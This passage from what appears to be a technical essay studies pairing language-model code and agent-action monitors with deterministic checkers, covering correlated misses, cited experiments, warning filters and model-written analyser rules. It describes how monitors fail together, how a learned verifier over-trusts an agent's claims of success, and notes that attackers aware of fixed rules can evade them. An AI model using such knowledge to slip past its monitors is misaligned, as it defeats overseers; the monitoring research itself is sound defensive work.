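Unequal miss rates lower the maximum possible φ. A and the analyser can't jointly miss more than the 30 per cent of faults that A misses, so their φ can be at most 0.80.

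When both checkers are good, even a small correlation between their misses greatly increases the share of faults that get past both. If two checkers each missed 1 per cent of faults independently, 1 fault in 10,000 would get past both. If their misses had a correlation (φ) of 0.1, about 11 in 10,000 would.

Studies of code checkers seldom report φ, but it can sometimes be calculated from published counts. The recalls and overlap in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, for example, give a φ of about 0.49 between two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. The totals that Li and colleagues give for a language model and an analyser, Claude Code and CodeQL, are compatible with any φ from −0.39 to 0.25, so those totals alone don't show whether the correlation is positive.

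### Why separately built checkers fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Writing every program several times was expensive, so the method interested mostly builders of safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

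The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 tests on which two or more failed.

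Versions from different universities also shared failures. Several students had made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student checked whether the angle they form was zero but forgot about 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

One of several explanations Knight and Leveson suggest is that compilers and tests may tend to catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer, while common misconceptions survive because standard checks rarely detect them. They didn't test this. If it is right, an unusually high share of the faults left in code that has passed several checkers will be hard for any checker to detect.

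The extra versions still helped on average, despite the dependence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that three-version systems with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions in this experiment. However, some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

A mathematical explanation came from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a particular x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

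joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that the multiplication argument predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two programs written independently can therefore fail together more often than multiplication predicts. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a random program fails 0.58 per cent of the time and a random pair fails together 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often as multiplication predicts.

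The theory also applies to checkers, because a checker is a program, a faulty change is one of its inputs, and a miss is a failure.

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

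joint failure rate = p1·p2 + Cov(θ1, θ2)

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance between their failure probabilities is negative, and both fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical argument for pairing a learned monitor with a deterministic checker instead of another learned monitor.

Suppose half of the company's faults are injection flaws and the other half are missing permission checks.

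| Share of faults missed | Injection (500) | Missing permission checks (500) | All 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyser | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Monitor A | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Monitor B | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Analyser and A both miss | 0% | 54% | 27% |
| Analyser and B both miss | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Within each type of fault, multiplying the separate rates for B and the analyser gives exactly their joint rate. This is 15 per cent for both types, from 20 per cent of 75 per cent for one and 60 per cent of 25 per cent for the other. The two are negatively correlated overall only because each is strong on the type of fault where the other is weak.

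Monitor A misses a larger share of permission faults than of injection faults, as the analyser does. That alone would raise their joint miss rate from 12 to 18 per cent. The rest of the increase, to 27 per cent, comes from the permission faults. Both checkers miss the same 54 per cent of these, while multiplying their separate miss rates predicts 36 per cent. Some permission faults may be harder than others for both checkers, or A may have learned from labels that the analyser produced.

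### A checker that may be perfect for one kind of error

Multiplication is safe in one special case, even though some inputs are harder than others. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup is simple and hard-wired, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it is used.

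Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple system is not perfect. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p·q

The inequality holds because perfection is a property of the whole simple system and does not vary between demands. A demand that defeats the complex system may well be difficult, but that is not evidence about whether the simple system is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby also make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

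Some static analysers are designed to be sound for a class of error, meaning they report every error of that class, though usually with more false alarms. Suppose such an analyser covers memory errors, the monitor misses 30 per cent of them, and the engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the analyser has a flaw that makes it miss some. The expected joint miss rate for memory errors is then at most 0.6 per cent. This is an average over two possibilities, since the pair misses no memory errors if the analyser has no such flaw but could miss up to 30 per cent if it does.

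The result doesn't help with the company's analyser, which is known to miss faults of every type in the table, so q is 1 and the bound is the monitor's own miss rate. Even a sound analyser offers no guarantee for errors outside the classes it covers, or for code it failed to process. Semgrep's silent parser errors in the study by Tang and colleagues show how easily an analyser can fail to process code without reporting it.

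Both checkers may also rest on the same wrong requirement, such as a specification that doesn't list invoices as private. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that a common cause defeats both systems:

probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C)·p·q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for systems like the reactor's, where engineers have examined the safety requirements in great detail. A company whose business rules are partly unwritten should assume a much larger C, and for permission faults C could easily be the largest term. The estimates of p and q can also depend on each other, because engineers who see the complex system fail in testing may doubt that anyone understood the requirements, and so trust the simple system less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a system that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability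 of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

A parser is the checker that comes closest to perfect, since Python's own parser determines in practice which text is valid Python. It can be worth pairing with a language model despite its simplicity. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found a model that approved large amounts of code the parser rejects.

Fetanat studied versions of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that were further trained to solve coding problems. A larger model of the same family, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged their answers to 421 problems without running the code. When Fetanat generated new answers from two of the trained versions, 63 and 67 per cent were not valid Python, mostly because of surplus or mismatched closing brackets. For the version with 67 per cent invalid answers, the judge approved 83 per cent of the valid answers and 61 per cent of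 the invalid ones. Of its approvals for that version, 59 per cent went to code that cannot run.

The summary score concealed the damage because it counted a problem as solved if the judge approved at least one of 128 attempts.

| Requirement for at least one of 128 attempts | Problems solved, undamaged base model | Problems solved, damaged version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge approves | 97% | 96% |
| Judge approves and the code parses | 97% | 67% |
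| Code passes the tests | 44% | 28% |

Both models' test scores are too low because many prompts didn't state the function name the tests required. None of the invalid answers passed a test.

This was a single incident with an unknown cause, and the judge is far behind current models. The judge also read each full answer, while the parser received only the extracted code. In a pipeline that runs the parser, the judge's mistakes on syntax would do no harm, since the joint miss rate for syntax errors would be zero. But a team that removes the parser because the monitor is more sophisticated could lose a check that the monitor does not replace.

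### Rules and language-model judges on 1,119 agent actions

The most direct measurement of how the misses of fixed rules and language models correlate covers agents' actions, not code changes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected verdicts on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them labelled "block", in areas such as shell commands, databases and cloud accounts. The deterministic checker was a set of 174 rules, each a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The learned monitors were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Every checker returned "allow", "warn", "review" or "block".

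| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product | Both miss | φ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

Multiplying the individual miss rates of the rules and a judge gives almost exactly their joint miss rate. For the two judges, the same calculation is off by a factor of nearly five.

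Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, √(p1·p2) for two checkers. Two checkers count as two layers if the share of faults they both miss equals p1·p2. If the better checker misses only faults that the other also misses, they count as one layer or slightly more, depending on how far apart their miss rates are. The two Claude judges in the table together count as 1.3 layers, and the rules and Claude Opus count as 2.1. At the company, the analyser and monitor A count as 1.2 layers, and the analyser and monitor B count as 2.4.

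These figures use lenient scoring, which counts "review" (referring the action to a person) as a catch. Strict scoring counts it as a miss, as it would be if nobody were there to look at the action. The choice mattered most for GPT-5.5, which answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent under lenient scoring, by far the best of the judges, but an ordinary 9.8 per cent under strict scoring. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed when the scoring changed, and in each case lenient scoring made GPT-5.5 look better. Under strict scoring, any two judges amounted to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge amounted to between 1.9 and 2.1.

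Using judges from different companies made little difference to how strongly their misses correlated. Yang added a DeepSeek model for two of the three collections of actions, and its misses correlated with the other judges' about as strongly as the Claude models' misses did with each other.

Yang also measured the effect of adding a fourth checker to a panel of three judges. Under the strict rule, the 174 rules caught 17 to 28 dangerous actions that all three judges had missed, depending on which judges were on the panel, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. When "review" counted as a catch and GPT-5.5 was on the panel, the three judges missed only five dangerous actions. The rules caught three of those, and a fourth judge caught none.

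Next, Yang extended the rules with a pack written for cloud services. The pack cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. Nearly all of its new catches were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions when used alone, still added two or three catches to each panel under the strict rule. Ranking these additions by how much they improved the rules' standalone score would therefore have overrated the cloud pack.

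The rules did well partly because their developers had seen many of the test cases. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added rules after failures on another, and the rules missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of these two. In the third collection, which covers areas such as cloud accounts and build systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9 per cent). At that miss rate, independent errors help little, because a checker that misses half of all dangerous actions also misses about half of those the other checker misses.

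The third collection probably also makes the rules and judges look more independent than they are. The judges missed far fewer of its actions than the rules did, so adding it to the other two lowers the overall correlation, just as the two types of fault did for monitor B. Yang also reports the odds ratio between the rules' misses and each judge's, which is 1 if they are unrelated. Across the four judges, it ranges from 0.7 to 2.2 in the pooled data and from 1.7 to 4.0 when Yang compares actions only within the same collection. None of the four within-collection associations is statistically significant, but all are positive. On a separate set of risky commands from another research team, most of which every checker missed, the rules' and judges' misses were about midway between independent and completely overlapping.

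Yang does not claim to have shown independence. The main test, which Yang wrote down before collecting the new verdicts, required evidence that the odds ratio lay between one half and two. No pair passed after correction for the number of tests, and the interval for the odds ratio between the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs of rules and judge passed a looser test, which required only that φ be below 0.3. Yang discarded that test because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related also passed it.

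Seven joint misses in 560 cases are too few to show whether the two kinds of checker fail independently, since they are compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Better checkers produce even fewer joint misses, so testing their independence takes more cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

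Yang sent 112 batches of actions to Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of this was the log field that recorded which model had replied, so anyone who repeats the measurement would need to check that field.

How far the results carry over to code review is uncertain. A dangerous command often contains a string that a pattern can match, whereas a missing permission check does not. Yang's rules are also much simpler than an analyser that traces data through a program. Nobody was trying to evade the checkers either, and Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

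### When similar models write and check the code

Two language models might miss the same faults because those faults are hard, or because the models learned similar habits from similar data. Yang tried to separate these two causes of the judges' shared errors. The estimated share due to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the measure of difficulty, but the remainder isn't proof of shared habits.

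The same question arises between the model that writes code and the one that checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the theory of coincident failures to this pair. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer makes a certain kind of mistake on task x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the mistake if it is there. Then

escape rate = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

If the model that writes the code and the monitor have both learned that looking up a record by its number is normal, the writer will tend to leave out the ownership check on the same tasks where the monitor doesn't notice that it's missing, so the covariance between the two errors is positive. Testing the monitor on faults from other sources would then overstate its recall on the code it will actually receive.

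Ghanem proposes to measure this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If a monitor fails to flag 60 per cent of the missing permission checks in the company agent's code and 40 per cent of those in code by human programmers, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets of faults are equally hard to detect. Planted faults are often easier to detect than natural ones, so a monitor that has nothing in common with the agent could still have a ratio above 1 when the agent's own faults are compared with planted ones. Running an unrelated monitor on both sets would help reveal a difference in difficulty, because its ratio should be close to 1 if the sets are comparable.

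Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that models of one family fail together when they write, defend and attack software, but says that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles. The related studies that Ghanem cites are consistent with this. They found that models that evaluate text favour their own output, that the errors of different models have become more alike as the models have improved, and that coding agents had substantial common failures in two 2026 repetitions of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Buying the monitor from a different vendor may not help much, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Yang's result with DeepSeek fits that explanation, although shared difficulty could also explain it.

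A deterministic checker is unaffected by the habits that the monitor shares with the code's writer, but only for the classes of fault its rules cover. The monitor is the only check for other classes, so shared habits do the most damage there.

Some apparent blind spots are gaps in the instructions. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five tasks, including three games and the scaling of a web service, and checks to detect when something the programs relied on had changed. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In four of the five tasks, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52 to 89 per cent of the failures. In three of those four, a simple outside rule, which raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number, missed only 7 to 9 per cent.

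When someone drew its attention to the program, Codex repaired at least 90 per cent of the failures its checks had missed in each of the three tasks for which Cao and colleagues report this, without being told what had changed. It also wrote much better checks when the instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back. Its miss rate fell from 69 to 6 per cent in one game and from 95 to 0 per cent in a task that used several office applications. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84 to 100 per cent of failures.

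These were failures of running programs, and the agents were writing checks rather than reviewing code. Still, the experiment suggests an easy test to run before concluding that the two checkers share a blind spot. The team can tell the monitor which kinds of fault the analyser doesn't cover and that no later check will catch them, then measure its residual recall again.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

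All the joint miss rates above come from cases where the faults were already known. A company normally doesn't know how many faults its code has, but it can try to estimate the total from the overlap between two checkers. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was presumably about a fifth of all the fish.

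Suppose one checker finds n1 faults, the other finds n2, and m of the faults are the same. Then

estimated total = n1·n2 / m

People have to remove the false alarms first and match the two checkers' finds by cause, since a wrong match changes m directly.

The analyser finds 600 faults and monitor A finds 700, with 570 in common, so the estimated total is 737. Since the two have already found 730, the company would conclude that about seven faults remain, when there are really 270. With monitor B the estimate is 1,200, which is 200 too high.

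The method assumes that the checkers find faults independently. If their findings are positively correlated, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low. A negative correlation makes the estimate too high. Yang's counts can be used to test this on real verdicts, because the number of dangerous actions is known to be 560.

| Pair | Found by at least one | Estimated total | True total | Estimated still missing | Really missing |
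|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company: analyser and A | 730 | 737 | 1,000 | 7 | 270 |
| Company: analyser and B | 850 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 350 | 150 |
| Yang: Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 531 | 533 | 560 | 2 | 29 |
| Yang: rules and Claude Opus | 553 | 561 | 560 | 8 | 7 |

The estimate from the two judges is only 5 per cent below the true total, but it puts the number of undetected dangerous actions at two instead of 29. When two similar monitors mostly agree, a company can therefore wrongly conclude that few dangerous actions remain undetected.

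Estimating each type of fault separately removes the bias if the correlation comes from differences between types. The analyser finds 400 of the injection faults and B finds 125, with 100 in common, which gives an estimate of 500. For permission faults, the analyser finds 200 and B finds 375, with 150 in common, which also gives 500. The two estimates add up to 1,000, the true total.

The same correction fails for monitor A. The estimate for injection faults is right, at 500. For permission faults, the analyser and A each find 200, with 170 in common, which gives an estimate of 235. The total of 735 is no better than before, because the two checkers miss the same permission faults. The company could not tell from the counts that the correction had worked for B and not for A.

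A random sample reviewed by people is a much safer second catch, because random selection cannot favour the faults that the analyser finds. Suppose experts read 2,000 of the company's 20,000 changes without seeing any flags, and find 100 faults, 60 of which the analyser had flagged. The analyser's recall is then about 60 per cent, so the 600 faults it found imply a total of about 1,000, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 870 to 1,200. At the pace of the audit that He and colleagues cite, the reading would take about 650 hours. The estimated total will still be too low if the reviewers mainly overlook faults that the analyser also misses.

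## Ways of combining a monitor with deterministic checkers

A team that runs both a monitor and an analyser must decide what to do when their verdicts differ. It can stop a change if either one flags it, or only if both do. It can also run one checker on what the other lets through, give the analyser's findings to the monitor as evidence, or have a model write new rules for the analyser.

The table shows the company's first two options, assuming each monitor flags 5 per cent of sound changes whether or not the analyser flags them too.

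| A change stops if | Faults stopped with A | Faults stopped with B | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the analyser flags it | 600 | 600 | 1,900 |
| either flags it | 730 | 850 | 2,850 |
| both flag it | 570 | 250 | 95 |

The 2,850 false alarms include two each for 95 sound changes that both checkers flag, since a reviewer has to read both warnings.

### Stopping a change if either checker flags it

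Flagging code whenever either the analyser or the monitor flags it can't lower recall compared with using the analyser alone, but it can't reduce false alarms either. It is worth doing when the monitor finds faults that the analyser misses and missing a fault is much worse than doing an extra review. The loss in precision can exceed the gain in recall, as it did when Croft and colleagues merged noisy analysers with their predictors.

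Once the monitor is running, a team can recover some precision by switching off some of the analyser's rules. Suppose one rule produces 600 of the company's 1,900 false alarms and catches ten faults, eight of which monitor B also flags. Switching the rule off would avoid 600 reviews and miss two faults, compared with ten if the team weren't running B.

### Stopping a change only if both flag it

Requiring flags from two checkers removes most false alarms, but it also misses every fault that only one checker finds. Monitor A is the better choice here, as it was for corroborating the analyser's warnings. This arrangement suits a pipeline in which a false alarm is very disruptive, for instance because a flag stops work and nobody is available to review it.

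A common version of this arrangement is a warning filter, a model that reads each of the analyser's warnings with some of the code and dismisses those it classifies as false. A filter can't recover a fault that the analyser missed, because it assesses only the analyser's warnings. The second version of the invoice page produces no warning about the missing authorisation, so the filter can't catch that fault. Even with a perfect filter, the company would still catch 600 faults and miss 400. An imperfect filter also dismisses warnings about some real faults. If it keeps a share k of the correct warnings, recall falls from c to c·k.

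Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's own analyser, BkCheck, scans every commit. A developer reads each alarm, and a second person checks any the developer considers false. The five employees the researchers interviewed said each reading takes about ten minutes.

The dataset contains 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, mostly in C and C++. Reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real. All concern null pointers, division by zero or out-of-bounds array access. The simplest filter asked a model whether each alarm was real. A second, LLM4SA, also supplied the code around the reported line, including the functions that call it and those it calls. A third, LLM4PFA, used static analysis to extract the conditions on the path to the suspected bug and had the model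 work out whether they could all hold at once. The researchers ran every query three times and took the majority answer.

| Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple question, Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 40% |
| LLM4SA, DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 14% | 91% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA, Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% | 94% |
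| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% | 93% |
| LineVul, without retraining | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 76 per cent of the alarms are false, so a filter can score 76 per cent by dismissing every alarm. LineVul, the older detector from the audit of vulnerability labels, did this. The most accurate filter dismissed about 22 real bugs, while the one with Claude Opus 4 was one point less accurate but dismissed about 13.

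The filters took between 2 and 110 seconds per alarm and cost at most 12 cents. Du and colleagues also report that a model's written explanation cuts the time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. But their best filters fell short of the 90 per cent recall that they say companies expect, so they suggest using a filter to replace only one of the two rounds of review.

The filters had the most trouble with long functions and many nested conditions. The alarms that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average. Results in live use could be worse, because the researchers left out alarms with missing context and those that reviewers couldn't settle. But all four language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may lose fewer bugs.

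Suppose a filter did as well on the company's 2,500 warnings as LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 did at Tencent. It would dismiss 1,786 false alarms and 72 real faults, raising precision from 24 to 82 per cent and lowering recall from 60 to 53 per cent. At about 20 minutes per review, the company would save 600 hours, or 8.4 hours for each real fault dismissed. A filter with Qwen-3-Coder's rates would save another 42 hours but dismiss 54 more real faults, which is less than an hour saved for each additional fault.

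Learned filters for analyser warnings are older than language models. Yerramreddy, Mordahl and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical assessment of machine learning approaches for triaging reports*, trained several kinds of classifier on 400 warnings from a Java analyser, and the best judged 89 per cent of them correctly. They note that they could not count the flaws the analyser missed, because nobody knew all the security flaws in the programs. Their other data came from two model checkers that label every program safe or unsafe, and a classifier that learns to spot wrong "safe" verdicts could recover missed faults. A filter that is given only warnings cannot do this, but a team can remove the limit by also giving the model the code that passed.

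### Running the cheap checker first

In a cascade, a later checker receives only what an earlier one passes on. If the analyser runs first and passes on only unflagged changes, the monitor has less code to process. The saving at the company would be small, because 17,500 of the 20,000 changes would still reach the monitor. Running both at the same time, as GitHub now does with its agent's security and review tools, costs a little more but gives results sooner.

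A cascade can also hide faults. The invoice page described earlier has a harmless MD5 warning and a missing permission check. If the analyser flags the page, a reviewer dismisses the warning, and the change is then merged directly, the monitor never examines it. Changes that a reviewer has cleared or an agent has repaired should therefore still go to the monitor.

The saving is much larger if the first checker rejects most of its inputs. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had a small model write 128 programs for each of many contest problems. A second model, the ranker, scored the programs without running them. The table gives the chance that the top-ranked program among 64 random attempts was correct.

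| How the system picks a program | Correct | Programs processed per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ranker alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| Syntax check, then ranker | 6.6% | 25 |
| One test, then ranker | 16.9% | 58 |
| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 66 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The syntax check barely helped, because it removed only about 1 per cent of the programs and the ranker had already ranked those low, at 97th of 128 on average. Tests removed over 90 per cent, including many programs that looked right but contained a small slip, such as `/` where the program needed integer division (`//`).

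Orlanski and colleagues also cite the average rank of the programs that failed the tests, 65th of 128, as evidence that the ranker had overrated them. This is weak evidence, because nearly all the programs failed, so their average rank must be close to the middle. The rise from 6.3 to 16.9 per cent is much more convincing. The table also shows that the tests accounted for most of the gain, because running ten tests without the ranker scored within a point of running ten tests with it and was almost twice as fast. The ranker added slightly more, 2.3 points, with programs from a larger model.

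A learned score and tests can contribute more equally. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from GitHub. A learned verifier read each attempt and estimated the chance that it was correct. Another model wrote new tests, and the projects' existing tests showed whether an attempt had broken something else. The hybrid method kept the attempts with the highest learned scores, discarded those that broke existing tests, ranked the rest by how many new tests they passed, and used the learned score to break ties.

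Choosing by tests alone solved 43.7 per cent of the tasks, the learned verifier alone solved 42.8 per cent, and the hybrid solved 51 per cent. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4 per cent of tasks. Combining the verifier with only the existing tests solved 47.4 per cent, so the new tests added another 3.6 points.

The two methods had different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones, which left many attempts tied. The learned verifier could separate these attempts, but it relied partly on the agent's own account of its work. Without the record of the agent's steps, the attempts it chose solved only 37.6 per cent of tasks. When it wrongly approved one attempt, it gave most attention to passages in which the agent declared the fix a success. A team whose monitor reads an agent's reasoning as well as its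 code should check whether the monitor also relies on the agent's claims of success.

The two kinds of verifier still had similar scores with a much stronger coding model. In *SWE-RM* (2025), a test-based verifier reached 67.6 per cent and an earlier learned verifier reached 65.4 per cent on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. All of these systems choose among many attempts at one task, whereas a merge gate usually gets a single change.

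The learned model can also run first and select which code gets a slow check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) does this with attempts at coding and maths problems. The model's score needn't be a calibrated probability, but it has to rank correct attempts above incorrect ones more often than not. On maths problems, an average AUC of about 0.6 was enough to beat checking in random order. Running the monitor first is risky in a merge gate, because faulty code that the monitor rates as low-risk never reaches the checker. It makes sense when the checker is too slow to run on every change, such as a model checker that often times out.

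### Giving the model the checker's findings

The Tencent filters show how much an analyser's evidence can help a model. Claude Opus 4 judged 40 per cent of the alarms correctly when asked directly and 93 per cent with LLM4PFA. The model and the alarms were the same, so the gain came from the path conditions and from the way LLM4PFA breaks the question into steps, though the study doesn't measure their effects separately.

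The effect on recall depends on what the model receives besides the analyser's warnings. If it receives only the warnings, it can only filter them. If it also receives the whole change, it can search for faults that the analyser missed, and the analyser's record of where untrusted data goes may help it. But a list of findings might also lead the model to overlook faults in the rest of the code, and an empty list might make it less likely to flag anything. The company could test for this by running the monitor on the residual set with and without the analyser's output and comparing residual recall and false alarms.

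*QLPro* connects the language model and CodeQL more closely. CodeQL first lists the functions that a Java project calls, and the model sorts them into sources and sinks. Its verdict on one function depended on the others in the prompt, so it judges each function in three different groups and takes the majority answer. It then pairs sources with sinks and writes a CodeQL rule for each pair. If a rule doesn't compile, a model reads the error and suggests a correction. The researchers tested the system on ten projects with 62 known vulnerabilities.

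| Rules from | Rules that compiled, of 1,924 | Vulnerabilities found, of 62 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeQL's own library | | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,347 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 with thinking | 1,452 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o-mini | 1,522 | 31 |
| Two instances of Claude 3.7 with thinking | 1,749 | 41 |

The gain of 17 finds must come from the new rules, because CodeQL's engine was the same throughout. A single model accounts for five of the 17, and the second instance for the other twelve. The number of rules that compiled can't fully explain the gain, because thinking alone added 105 working rules and no finds, while the second instance added 297 rules and 12 finds. The second instance may have fixed rules for especially important pairs, or the system may have benefited from more attempts.

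The published results can't settle this, because the researchers didn't test a single instance with the same number of calls, or the system without the three-way vote. They also didn't report the number of false alarms, which could be large with 1,749 rules running on ten projects. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the extra detections were worth having. The system did find six previously unknown vulnerabilities that CodeQL's own rules had missed, and developers have confirmed two of them.

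### Having a model write new rules

A rule written by a model works like any other rule, so it takes little compute to run, and people can read and correct it. The number of detections it adds depends on the monitor. For example, the company's rule about private tables adds 70 detections to monitor A's but only ten to monitor B's, because B had already flagged the other 70 faults that the rule catches. Even with B, the rule replaces 70 uncertain scores with warnings that a developer can trace to a stated reason. Having a model write rules is worthwhile when a fault keeps recurring in a form that a rule can describe.

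*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write such rules, using 300 tasks built from published vulnerabilities in 167 projects. The agent received the developers' patch and had 50 minutes to write a checker for CodeQL or the Clang Static Analyzer. To pass, the checker had to flag the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, and raise few false alarms in a broader scan. A language model also had to approve the checker's logic and how the agent had worked.

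Averaged over seven models in three agent programs, 32.3 per cent of attempts passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode, reached 45.3 per cent. But 73.7 per cent of attempts produced a checker that distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one, so a team that tested new checkers only on the bug that prompted them would accept more than twice as many as passed. Part of the gap arises because attempts also had to meet requirements on working method and normal completion. Dropping these requirements raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate from 40 to 49 per cent.

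In the broader scan, an average of 3.9 per cent of the accepted checkers' judged warnings were false, but the scan produced only about one warning for every two checkers. Many of these checkers may catch little beyond the original bug. Agents also relied heavily on running their checkers to test them. When He, Wang and colleagues hid the results of these runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate fell to 13 per cent, though other conditions also changed.

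A team often has only a description of the fault and no patch. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write 113 checks from Android's standard analyser, given their written descriptions. One check warns against starting a secure random-number generator from a fixed seed. Within five tries, between 30 and 65 per cent of the checks passed their original tests, depending on the model and prompt. When the models could also consult the documentation and see compiler errors and messages from failed tests, between 57 and 85 per cent passed. The second set of results required existing tests, which a team with a new rule may not have.

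Documentation helped more checks compile but did not improve their logic. Of the 441 checks that compiled and still failed, 87 per cent missed something they should have reported. The scoring penalised unwanted warnings only on test inputs that were supposed to be clean, so it may have understated false alarms. A team should therefore test a new check on several variants of the fault as well as on sound code.

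Models can also maintain a whole set of rules. Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, had one model write rules from scratch for the open-source analyser Joern while a second model criticised the findings. Neither model was given the correct labels. On a synthetic Python benchmark with 452 vulnerable and 778 safe cases, the rules reached an average recall of 73 per cent and precision of 78 per cent over eight runs. Their F1, which combines recall and precision, was 0.74, compared with 0.30 for CodeQL with its standard rules and 0.70 after an agent had tuned those rules using the labels.

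Like a warning filter, the critic caused some real vulnerabilities to be missed. The first model changed its rules to remove 665 findings that the critic had doubted, and 97 of those were real vulnerabilities. Without the critic, recall was higher, at 83 per cent, but precision fell to 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few runs. A run used about 254 million input tokens and cost hundreds of dollars, which is reasonable for rules that a company will use for years but not for a rule that will catch a single fault. In a small pilot on real projects, rules written by agents caught 10 of 19 vulnerabilities that were introduced after the rules were written.

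### When the added detections are worth their cost

Adding a monitor is worthwhile if

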